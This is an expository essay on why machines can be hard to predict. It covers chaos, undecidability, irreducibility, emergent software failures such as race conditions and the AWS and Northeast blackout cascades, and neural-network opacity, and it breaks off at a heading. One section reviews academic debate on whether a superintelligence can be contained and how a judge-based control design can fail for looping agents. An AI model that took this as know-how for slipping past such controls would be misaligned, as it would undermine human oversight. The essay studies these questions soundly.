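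Digital machines are easier to predict because, as Turing noted, small physical errors in them die out. In *When More Data Become Less Informative*, Velichko and Pham (2026) ran the logistic map on a small microcontroller and on an ordinary computer, using the same 32-bit arithmetic. The two agreed to the last bit over a million values. Anyone with a copy of the program and the starting number can therefore predict such a chip's output exactly, even though the logistic map is a standard example of chaos.

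The chip's sequence must also eventually repeat, because a 32-bit number has a limited set of possible values. Once the sequence returns to a value it has already visited, it loops from then on. Velichko and Pham tried 10,000 random starting values, and every sequence had begun to repeat by step 7,612. The chip's behaviour is therefore very predictable, although it imitates the ideal map poorly.

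Small differences matter again when a program takes its inputs from the physical world. A walking robot's software may be deterministic, but if its next step depends on the exact angle of its foot, anyone predicting that step has to know the angle as precisely as the robot's sensors report it.

### Questions that no general method can answer

Even if an observer knows a machine's exact state and rules, there may be questions about its behavior that no general method can answer. The best-known example is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever.

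Suppose someone had written a program H that always answered this correctly. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H prints either "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then build H into another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D takes the text of some program as its input.
2. D uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
3. If H prints "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.

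When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H prints that D halts, and it halts if H prints that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Mathematicians call a question *undecidable* if no program can answer every case of it correctly.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs compute. *Rice's theorem* applies to any property of a program's results, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program doubles every number it receives. For any program A and input w, we can write a new program that receives a number y, runs A on w, ignores the result, and then prints 2y. The new program doubles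 numbers only if A halts on w. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either.

These theorems show that no single method can give a correct yes or no for every possible program. Many particular programs can still be analyzed. A program consisting only of the instruction "print 2y" clearly doubles its input, and programmers have proved much larger pieces of software correct. A checker can also be right about many programs and print "don't know" for the others. Any question about what a program does within a fixed number of steps can be answered by running it. For example, running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within that limit.

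Strictly, the halting problem is not even undecidable for real computers, because their memory is finite. If such a machine, left to itself, enters the same state twice, it will loop forever, so an observer could in principle watch until it either stops or repeats. With only 1,000 bits of memory, though, that could take 2^1000 steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, add that checking a computer in this way would take a much bigger computer, and checking the bigger one would take one bigger still. They propose designing AI systems so that the number of states to check stays manageable, and give 2^80 as an example. (At a billion states per second, that is still 38 million years of work for one computer.)

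### Does undecidability make a superintelligence uncontainable?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued from these theorems that containing a superintelligence is impossible. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. To contain one, in their sense, a controller must stop it from acting whenever its action would harm people and let it act otherwise. The controller therefore needs a procedure that decides whether running a program R on an input D will cause harm.

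The paper proves that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people. Given any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people only if T halts on I, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem. The proof is sound and works the same way as the one about doubling.

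Applying this to a particular AI system requires further assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. They considered restricting the AI to programs that people can verify, but rejected this because such a system could not help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change.

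*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable, even though Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting what every program will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Solving the problems people care about, even better than people can, does not obviously require running every conceivable program.

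CSER's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. The definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires, because the controller must never block a harmless action. The proof does not apply to a cautious controller that blocks everything it can't show to be safe. Such a controller might block so much that the AI became useless, but how often that would happen depends on the AI and its tasks, and can't be determined from the halting problem.

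Melo and colleagues describe such a design, in which a counter forces the AI to stop after a fixed number of steps and a second program, the judge, inspects its output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output meets the judge's criteria. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want. The guarantee can fail for an AI agent, which acts in a loop, because the judge approves outputs one at a time and the loop may never end.

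In its reply, CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk. It does not claim that future AI systems will be easy to predict, but it rejects the idea that mathematics has already settled the matter for every program anyone could build.

### A billiard ball that computes

Undecidability arises even in the motion of a single ball bouncing without friction between fixed walls, as well as in programs that examine other programs. A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) shows how to design, for any Turing machine, a flat table on which the ball's path carries out that machine's computation. The ball's horizontal position encodes everything written on the tape as a string of digits. Sloping pieces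 of wall send the ball left if the current symbol is 0 and right if it is 1, and a slight change of slope rewrites the symbol.

So no algorithm can decide, for every such table and starting point, whether the ball will ever reach a given region or settle into a repeating path. This obstacle is separate from chaos because it remains even if the observer knows the ball's starting position exactly.

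Nobody could build the table, however, because its walls need infinitely many ever finer ripples. By Miranda and Ramos's formula, if the ball enters through a gap one metre wide, the pieces of wall that read the tape cell ten places from the start must be about 5 × 10^−16 metres wide, which is narrower than a proton. The first slight vibration would also destroy the information stored in a real ball's position, so sensitivity to small disturbances would make the ball unpredictable long before undecidability did.

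Similar results exist for fluids. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) constructed steady flows of a viscous fluid for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether a drifting particle will ever enter a given region. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) argues that being "Turing complete" in this fluid research differs in important ways from emulating a universal computer. The definition requires only that a particle's path enter a certain region exactly when the corresponding computation halts. Miranda and Ramos suggest that their own result may also bear on the motion of planets and moons, but they present this as an analogy.

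All these undecidable questions are about whether something will ever happen. Anyone with exact knowledge of the table can find out whether the ball will reach the region within its next thousand bounces by calculating those bounces one by one. The difficulty then is how long the calculation takes.

### When the only way to find out is to run it

We can predict the later states of some machines without working through every step. Turing's clicking wheel, for example, returns to the same position every three clicks, so after a million clicks it will be one position further on than it is now.

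The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems have no such shortcut, and that finding out what they will do takes about as much work as the systems perform. He calls this *computational irreducibility*. His favourite example is Rule 30, which governs a row of cells, each black or white, that all change together. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. If the row starts with a single black cell, the colours of that cell run black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continue with no obvious pattern.

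The pattern widens by one cell on each side at every step, so finding the colour of the middle cell after a billion steps by running every step means updating on the order of 10^18 cells. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offers prizes for answering three questions: whether there is a much faster way to calculate the middle cell's colour, whether its colours ever start to repeat, and whether black and white occur equally often in the long run. Each prize is $10,000, according to MathWorld, a mathematical encyclopedia.

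When Wolfram announced the prizes, the evidence for irreducibility in Rule 30 was mostly experimental. The colours had not begun to repeat in the first billion steps, but he had no proof that they never would. MathWorld reports a theorem by Erica Jen that the colours of two adjacent cells, taken together, never settle into a repeating cycle. The theorem does not rule out a repeating cycle in one of the two cells alone.

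Theorists know more about Rule 110, another rule for a row of black and white cells. Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting pattern, it can carry out any computation a computer can. A drastic shortcut that worked for every starting pattern would therefore speed up all computation, which the time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, rules out. So irreducibility exists in some form. Wolfram makes the larger claim that nearly every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as any other system's, but this is a conjecture.

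An irreducible machine is predictable to an observer who can calculate faster than it runs. Someone who knows the machine's inputs and has a computer a thousand times faster can run a copy of its program and learn in 3.6 seconds what it will do over the next hour. This doesn't work if the machine already runs on the fastest hardware available.

A system can be irreducible in its details and still behave simply on a larger scale. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some irreducible systems of cells follow a simpler, predictable rule if the observer groups the cells into blocks and ignores the finer detail.

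### Large systems that are easy to predict

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, which collide constantly. Miranda and Ramos note that if the molecules were perfectly hard spheres, their motion would be mathematically the same as that of a billiard ball in a space with a huge number of dimensions. It is impossible in practice to forecast the path of one molecule. Yet the pressure on the container's walls is steady, and it doubles when the volume is halved at the same temperature.

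Averaging over many random events makes the result more predictable. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically misses 50 by about five, or a tenth of the expected number. In a million tosses, it typically misses 500,000 by about 500, or a thousandth. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses. For the molecules in a litre of air, the same reasoning gives random variations of less than one part in a hundred billion.

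Unpredictable sequences with simple rules can have predictable averages. The online edition of Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* reports 500,768 black cells among the first million in Rule 30's middle column, about what a fair coin might give. The logistic map spends a third of its steps below 0.25 from almost any starting value, although no forecaster can say which steps.

Engineers use a similar effect when they add spare parts. Suppose a computer has one chance in a thousand of failing during a flight. If three such computers vote on every command, the system fails only if at least two of them do. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is about three in a million, so the larger machine is much more predictable than a single computer. But if all three run the same program, a flaw that shows up on one flight in ten thousand will make them all give the same wrong answer. The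 system is then more than thirty times as likely to fail from this flaw as from two separate breakdowns.

A large system can also stay predictable if its parts don't affect one another. A wall of 100 lamps, each with its own pull cord, has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30, but it is no harder to predict than 100 separate lamps because each cord affects only one lamp. If the lamps are rewired so that each one switches according to its neighbours, following Rule 30, the number of possible states stays the same, but there may be no quicker way to predict the wall than to work through every step.

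### What "complex" would have to mean

The number of parts in a machine does not determine whether it is predictable. The logistic map can be unpredictable even though its state is a single number, and the pressure of a litre of air can be predicted without tracking its molecules, which are too numerous for anyone to track. The claim that simple machines are predictable and complex ones are not is therefore false if "complex" means having many parts, as people who make the claim usually intend.

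Researchers more often call a system complex when the interactions among its many parts, more than the parts themselves, determine what it does. This definition classifies the two walls of lamps correctly, but it still counts the double pendulum as simple. It also leaves out what the observer wants to know. The molecules of a gas interact constantly, but whether that matters depends on whether the observer is interested in one molecule or in the pressure.

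The claim holds only if "complex" means that the result the observer cares about depends on differences too small for the observer to measure, or on consequences too laborious to calculate in time. A machine that is not complex in this sense is predictable by definition. Finding out whether a given machine is simple in this sense requires analysing how errors spread through it and how much calculation a forecast would take. A short parts list or a one-page program is not enough to show that it is.

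## How interacting software parts produce behaviour nobody designed

In one kind of computer network, the cables form a tree. A message for every device travels up to the root, which sends it back down every branch. According to LibreTexts' *War Stories*, if someone disconnects a cable and leaves its end open, the electrical signal reflects from that end and the message returns to the root looking like a new one. The root sends it down every branch again, and it keeps circulating as fast as the network can carry it, even though every device is working as designed.

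Engineers call this *emergent behaviour*: behaviour of the whole that no part shows alone and that is hard to foresee from the parts. (AI researchers also use the word for abilities that a model unexpectedly acquires in training.)

### What "emergent" can mean

Philosophers use the word "emergence" for two different claims. In *strong emergence*, the whole has a power over its parts that does not come from anything the parts do. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, accepts that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no sign that science needs it. He instead proposes *weak emergence*, in which a large-scale state of a system follows from the rules for the parts and their starting conditions, but we can derive it only by simulating the system step by step.

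One example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell in a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has only five living cells, but it spreads across the grid in a disorderly way. Nobody knows a quick method for working out whether it will grow forever, but running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps, leaving some small stable patterns and six "gliders" that travel away.

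Bedau argues that even Laplace's all-knowing calculator would have to simulate the system, so the need to simulate is not a human weakness. His idea is close to Wolfram's computational irreducibility, applied to the large-scale states of a system. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, adds that the large-scale state must also be compressible, meaning it can be described more briefly than by listing what every part is doing. A glider meets this condition, unlike a patternless jumble of cells.

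Weak emergence is enough to explain how interacting programs produce behaviour nobody designed. Instructions, state and inputs determine what a group of programs does as fully as they determine what a single program does, provided the inputs include exactly when each message arrives. An engineer with a complete record of the instructions, state and inputs could replay any failure.

Many software surprises could be predicted without a simulation. Anyone who had thought about an open cable could have predicted the endless loop in a minute. Rushby argues in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that weak emergence only reflects ignorance, and that behaviour stops being emergent once people learn to explain it. He goes too far if some patterns in the Game of Life can only be predicted by running them, since no theory could then supply a shortcut. But he is right about most software failures, which went unpredicted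 because nobody thought to look for them.

Mogul (2006), in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, called for research into how emergent misbehaviour arises and how to detect it. One of his examples was London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed sideways when it opened in 2000. Walkers adjusted their steps to the sway, which made it worse. Students at Brown University who discussed the paper were not convinced that it described anything new. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, saw no conceptual difference between an architect who fails to predict a system's behaviour and one who builds a buggy system, and another student usually reacted to the examples by thinking that someone should fix the bug.

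That is reasonable advice once the failure has happened. Beforehand, checking each part may not reveal any bug. Rushby describes how a system can fail even when engineers have proved its parts correct. They may prove that components A and B together have a property P, and that A and C together have a property Q. When all three run together, P can still fail because some behaviour of C disturbs the exchange between A and B. Engineers can also omit a requirement from the list of things they prove. The designers of the tree network, for example, may never have written down that every message must eventually stop. Rushby says that American regulators certify only complete aeroplanes and engines because parts can interact unexpectedly.

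### When the result depends on timing

Two programs can each be correct and still produce a wrong answer together because of the order in which their steps run. Suppose a bank account holds $100. One program deposits $50 and another deposits $30. Each reads the balance, adds its deposit and writes the new total.

| Moment | Process A | Process B | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads $100 | | $100 |
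| 2 | | reads $100 | $100 |
| 3 | writes $150 | | $150 |
| 4 | | writes $130 | $130 |

The account should hold $180, but A's deposit has disappeared. Programmers call this a *race condition* because the result depends on which process acts first. The two reads and two writes can happen in six orders, and the balance is right in only two, when A finishes before B starts or B finishes before A starts.

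The bad orders may be very rare. If each process runs once a second at a random moment and takes a microsecond between reading and writing, the two will overlap about once in six days. A tester who runs the program a thousand times will probably see nothing wrong. Testing every order is impractical for longer programs, since two processes of 100 steps each can interleave in about 9 × 10^58 ways. Which order occurs depends on details such as how quickly a disk responds, which nobody normally records.

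The usual remedy is a lock, which a process must hold from when it reads the balance until it has written the new one. Programmers sometimes forget to include one. In the 1980s, race conditions in the Therac-25, a medical machine, led to radiation overdoses.

The classic data on such faults come from Tandem Computers, which sold machines that could keep working after a part failed. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) examined error logs from several dozen Tandem systems for the spooler, a program that queues documents for printing. Each spooler process stopped as soon as it detected an error, and a partner process then tried the same operation again. Of 132 software faults, only one happened again on the second try.

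Gray called faults that disappear on a retry *Heisenbugs*, and faults that come back *Bohrbugs*. He reasoned that testing and months of use had already removed most of the Bohrbugs. The remaining faults came from rare coincidences, such as a full disk or a race condition, and a retry usually works because the circumstances have changed slightly. Running two copies in lockstep does not help, because they fail together, as do computers that vote on their outputs but share a flawed program.

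The figure of 131 out of 132 comes from one mature program and includes only errors that a process detected. In the bank example, neither process would detect an error, so nothing would be retried. Gray also cites a study of an IBM operating system in which about 90 per cent of software faults had a recovery routine, and those routines succeeded 76 per cent of the time.

Even so, Gray's data show that people can control a system well without being able to predict its faults. He guessed that Tandem's four million lines of software contained several thousand faults, and nobody could say when any of them would next appear. Yet customers with more than 2,000 systems reported only 166 failures in seven months, or one per system every 7.8 years. Gray thought they reported about half of all failures, so the true rate would be one every 3.8 years. He estimated that conventional machines failed every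 week or two.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retrying works so well that most network software now does it automatically. It can also turn a brief fault into a long one.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. If it stalls for ten seconds, 7,000 requests pile up. Without retries, the server would use its spare capacity of 300 a second to clear the backlog in about 23 seconds.

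Now suppose that each customer's program sends a request up to three times, waiting one second for an answer each time. After the stall, the queue is several seconds long, so every request times out and the programs try again, raising the load to 3 × 700, or 2,100 requests a second. The server can handle fewer than half of these, so the queue keeps growing and answers arrive after the programs have stopped waiting. Almost no customers get an answer in time, even though the stall is long over and demand has not risen.

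If the same server normally receives 300 requests a second, retries can raise the load only to 900. The server can handle that, so the backlog shrinks, answers start to arrive in time and the retries stop. A bad enough stall can leave the server stuck only if it normally receives more than about 333 requests a second, a third of its capacity of 1,000.

At 700 requests a second, the server can behave in either of two steady ways, depending on the length of its queue. Someone who knows the whole program and the current demand, but not the queue, can't tell whether customers are getting answers. Even after the original fault ends, the operators can restore service only by turning customers away until the load falls far enough, or by restarting the server and emptying the queue.

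The server gets stuck because it spends its time on requests whose senders have given up. If it could recognise and discard those, it would have only 700 useful requests a second to complete, and it would recover without added capacity.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern the *metastable failure* and described these failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

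For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for real metastable failures. They present 22 cases at 11 organisations, including at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Most of the outages lasted hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55 per cent of cases, engineers recovered by cutting the load directly.

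These numbers don't show how often metastable failures happen, because companies publish reports mainly on their worst outages. The reports were also often so vague that Huang and colleagues had to use their own judgement. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls metastability a rare source of failure but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported outages.

Huang and colleagues say that bugs often trigger metastable failures, but that the root cause is not a specific bug or broken part. Operators deliberately accept the risk because spare capacity costs money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a store of recent answers that handles 90 per cent of requests, lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database suddenly receives ten times as many requests as it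 can handle.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace the problem to parts that disturb one another as each tries to restore order. In their simulation, a server receives 30 requests per step and can handle 35, and a client program resends any request that has waited four steps. The system recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one the number of unanswered requests grows without limit. They propose changing how the parts interact, without adding server capacity, either by making clients wait longer after each failed attempt or, better, by having the server answer new requests before retries.

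Unplanned behaviour can also arise without retries. Facebook's *Solving the mystery of link imbalance* describes a group of network links that were supposed to share traffic evenly. Sometimes most of the active connections ended up on one link, which stayed overloaded while the others sat idle.

Engineers can predict some of this behaviour. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing theory with simulation to find the conditions under which a service is vulnerable. For the server above, multiplying 700 by three is enough. Real services are harder to analyse because a request may pass through a chain of programs that different teams maintain. If three programs in a row each make up to three attempts, the program after them may receive 27 copies of a single request, even though each team chose a sensible setting. Even with a perfect analysis, engineers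 could not predict when the next stall will come. Fromm similarly argues in *Ten Questions about Emergence* that people can often predict what kinds of behaviour will appear in a complex system, but not exactly when.

### Failures that spread

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. In its 2004 final report, the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout traced it to northern Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy relied on a computer system to warn its operators of trouble on the grid.

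At 2:14 p.m. the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The operators did not know this, because a stalled alarm program shows no new alarms, and neither does a working one when there is no problem. At 2:41 the server running the program failed, and a backup server automatically took over the program, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

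Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None was carrying more than its rated load. Each time a line went out, its current moved to the remaining lines. At 4:05 another major line shut down because its protective relay responded to the heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. Over the next seven minutes or so, relays across the region disconnected lines and power stations to protect them from damage, which put more strain on the equipment still connected.

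The task force calculated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 could have prevented the cascade, which cut off some 61,800 megawatts. For most of the two hours before then, the people who could have done this did not know they needed to.

General Electric, which supplied the alarm software, later found that the program had stalled because of a race condition, in which two processes could write to the same data at the same time. The company said that the software had run for more than three million hours without this happening. The software fault alone would not have caused a blackout. The official report also blames FirstEnergy for neglecting the trees near its power lines and failing to understand the weaknesses of its own system, and it criticises the regional bodies that should have helped.

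The AWS outage of October 2025 started with a race condition too. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began in DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations, so that the failure of one will not stop the others. On the night of 19 October, they interfered with each other:

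1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor put one of the newest into effect.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. The other Enactor then cleaned up by deleting very old plans, including the one that had just come into use.

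As in the bank example, a process acted on information that another process had since changed. Every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared at 11:48 p.m., and the Enactors could not restore them because the deletion had left their records inconsistent.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the outage continued for almost 12 more hours. Amazon rents out computers through a service called EC2, which uses a management program to keep a temporary lease on each of its physical servers. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable, and the program then had so many to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the program's hosts, and by 5:28 the program had renewed all the leases.

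By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so newly started computers came into service before their connections worked. Automatic health checks on Amazon's load balancers, which share traffic among computers, alternated between failing and passing. Each failure removed equipment from service, even when it was healthy. At 9:36 engineers switched off part of this automation so that the working equipment could return. According to AWS, the event ended at 2:20 p.m. The addresses were missing for less than a fifth of the total time.

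Microsoft had a comparable outage on 12 November 2026. Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that an update Microsoft began releasing in July contained a defect, but ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Heavier traffic and reduced server capacity then exposed the defect, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent of the servers in a key gateway stopped responding. Microsoft's tests had missed it because its laboratories used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, on which the problem was milder.

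Measures that normally protect a service made Microsoft's Exchange outage worse. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that automatic failover, which moves work away from failed servers, overloaded the servers that still worked. Customers' programs then delayed the recovery by repeatedly trying to connect, according to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), and service took almost 18 hours to return to normal.

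The software-hosting company GitHub had an outage of almost eight hours in August 2026 that also spread through overload. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a helper program reached its limit during a new peak in traffic, and that the automatic scaling that should have added capacity monitored only the main program beside it.

Nobody can inspect all the software that trades in financial markets, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and GitHub could inspect all of their own. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded at one cent and others at over $100,000. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) reports the official finding that a single hurried sale of $4.1 billion in futures contracts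 set off the crash, as trading programs responded to the sale and to each other. According to the paper, software bugs did not cause the crash. The programs belonged to competing firms, and their interactions created conditions that none of the owners had foreseen.

Sommerville and colleagues conclude that such systems are non-deterministic and that nobody can completely predict them. Their example supports only the second claim. Each trading program could be deterministic, and an outsider still couldn't predict the market, because the firms keep their programs secret and change them without notice. No one person has the information needed to simulate the whole market, which is a more ordinary obstacle than strong emergence.

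### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two features will have serious accidents however well people run them. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect each other in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene. In a system with both, several small faults will eventually combine, and nobody will understand what is happening soon enough to stop it.

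Perrow's main evidence was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow found similar combinations of small faults in chemical plants, shipping and aviation. He thought adding safety devices might not help, because each one brings new interactions. He also thought managers of such systems face contradictory demands, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures.

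Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power plant. On the carriers, they found strict rules for routine work, but when things got busy, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly and checked each other's work. The researchers concluded that an organisation can meet both demands that Perrow thought contradictory.

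The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had never detonated by accident, so he expected the record to support the Berkeley group, but he found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan counted such cases in Perrow's favour, because a warning system had itself created the danger. A defender of the Berkeley view could reply that the officer did stop the planes.

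The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues have questioned whether the Berkeley studies test Perrow's theory. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that one mistake does not immediately lead to another. That makes the system less tightly coupled, so Perrow's theory would not predict frequent accidents there.

The software failures support Perrow's warning about safety devices. AWS's race condition could occur only because AWS ran several Enactors, which it did to make the service more reliable. When FirstEnergy's backup server took over, the program was still stalled. Microsoft's failover overloaded working machines. But these cases come from a list of failures, which omits the times when a backup took over and nobody noticed. Gray's data include the successes, at least indirectly. The machines he studied failed far less often than conventional ones because they had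 spare parts and automatic retries.

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable also doesn't specify how often they happen. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, disaster is practically certain in the very long run, but the system has a 97 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without one. So 30 years without a disaster can't refute Perrow, and operators can't use his theory to judge whether to expect an accident in their lifetimes.

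They can still do something about the two features Perrow identified. Rushby, who says his own diagnosis is very similar to Perrow's, suggests strict barriers that stop one program from writing into another's memory or using up its processor time. After the 2025 outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The checks may still give wrong results for reasons nobody has thought of, but they will take less equipment out of service before an engineer can step in.

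## Why trained neural networks stay hard to predict when every number is visible

People wrote the software behind these outages, so engineers could eventually find the instructions that explained each failure. That is rarely possible with a *neural network*, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. People write the code that trains and runs the network, but training produces the numbers that determine its behaviour. Someone can read every one of those numbers and still not know what the network will do.

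### How training sets the numbers

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule to the total and passes on the result.

Suppose a network with a single neuron has to decide whether a photograph contains a cow. Other software has already marked whether the picture shows grass (g) and a cow-shaped outline (c), using 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network computes

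score = a × g + b × c

and reports a cow if the score is above 0.5. Every training photograph shows either a cow on grass, which should score 1, or neither, which should score 0.

The training program starts with arbitrary weights, measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes the change and repeats. This method is called *gradient descent*. The error on a cow photograph is (a + b − 1)², which has the same slope for both weights, so they rise together:

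| Round | a (grass) | b (outline) | Score for a cow on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.080 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.128 | 0.856 |
| 3 | 0.757 | 0.157 | 0.914 |
| End | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The finished network classifies every training photograph correctly, but it scores a cow on a beach at 0.2 and misses it, and scores an empty meadow at 0.8 and reports a cow. If the weights had started at 0 and 0.6, they would have ended at 0.2 and 0.8, and the network would have classified both pictures correctly. Because grass and cows always appeared together in the training photographs, the starting values determined which of the two the network relied on more.

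Nobody wrote a rule that grass means cow. A reader can still spot the problem here because there are only two weights and each has a label. Qwen3-235B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights. Reading them aloud at one per second would take more than 7,000 years, and most of them connect one unlabelled neuron to another. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who study the insides of such models, compare these models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also emerge without anyone programming them. They think understanding a model is closer to biology than to engineering.

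A language model learns mainly by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by rewarding some outputs over others. They may also write down how they want the model to behave. No sentence in that document corresponds to a particular weight, so engineers can't check the model against it item by item, as they can with the states and transitions listed in a telephone's design.

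### Opaque but partly predictable

Turing expected this difficulty. In his 1950 paper, he suggested building a simple "child" program and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what led to a reward. He noted that this did not assume the machine had feelings. He also thought it was probably wise to include a random element, because a learning machine searches for behaviour that satisfies its teacher, and many solutions are likely to be satisfactory.

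Turing argued that a machine that learns only seems paradoxical. In his account, the rules that describe everything it will ever do stay fixed, and learning changes more modest rules that hold only temporarily. In a neural network, the procedure for multiplying and adding stays fixed while the weights change.

Turing thought the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

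A machine is *opaque* to people who don't understand how it works, even if they can read every part of it. Opacity is different from unpredictability. The developers of a network that reads handwritten postcodes may have no idea what most of its weights do, yet they can predict that it will read a neatly written 7 as a 7. Conversely, the logistic map has a rule that fits on one line, but nobody can forecast its values for long. An opaque machine can also produce results that people have good reason to trust, such as a mathematical proof that a computer has checked.

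People who have the weights can also predict an opaque network's output by running a copy on the same input, though in practice the copy often gives a different answer.

### Why the same question gets different answers

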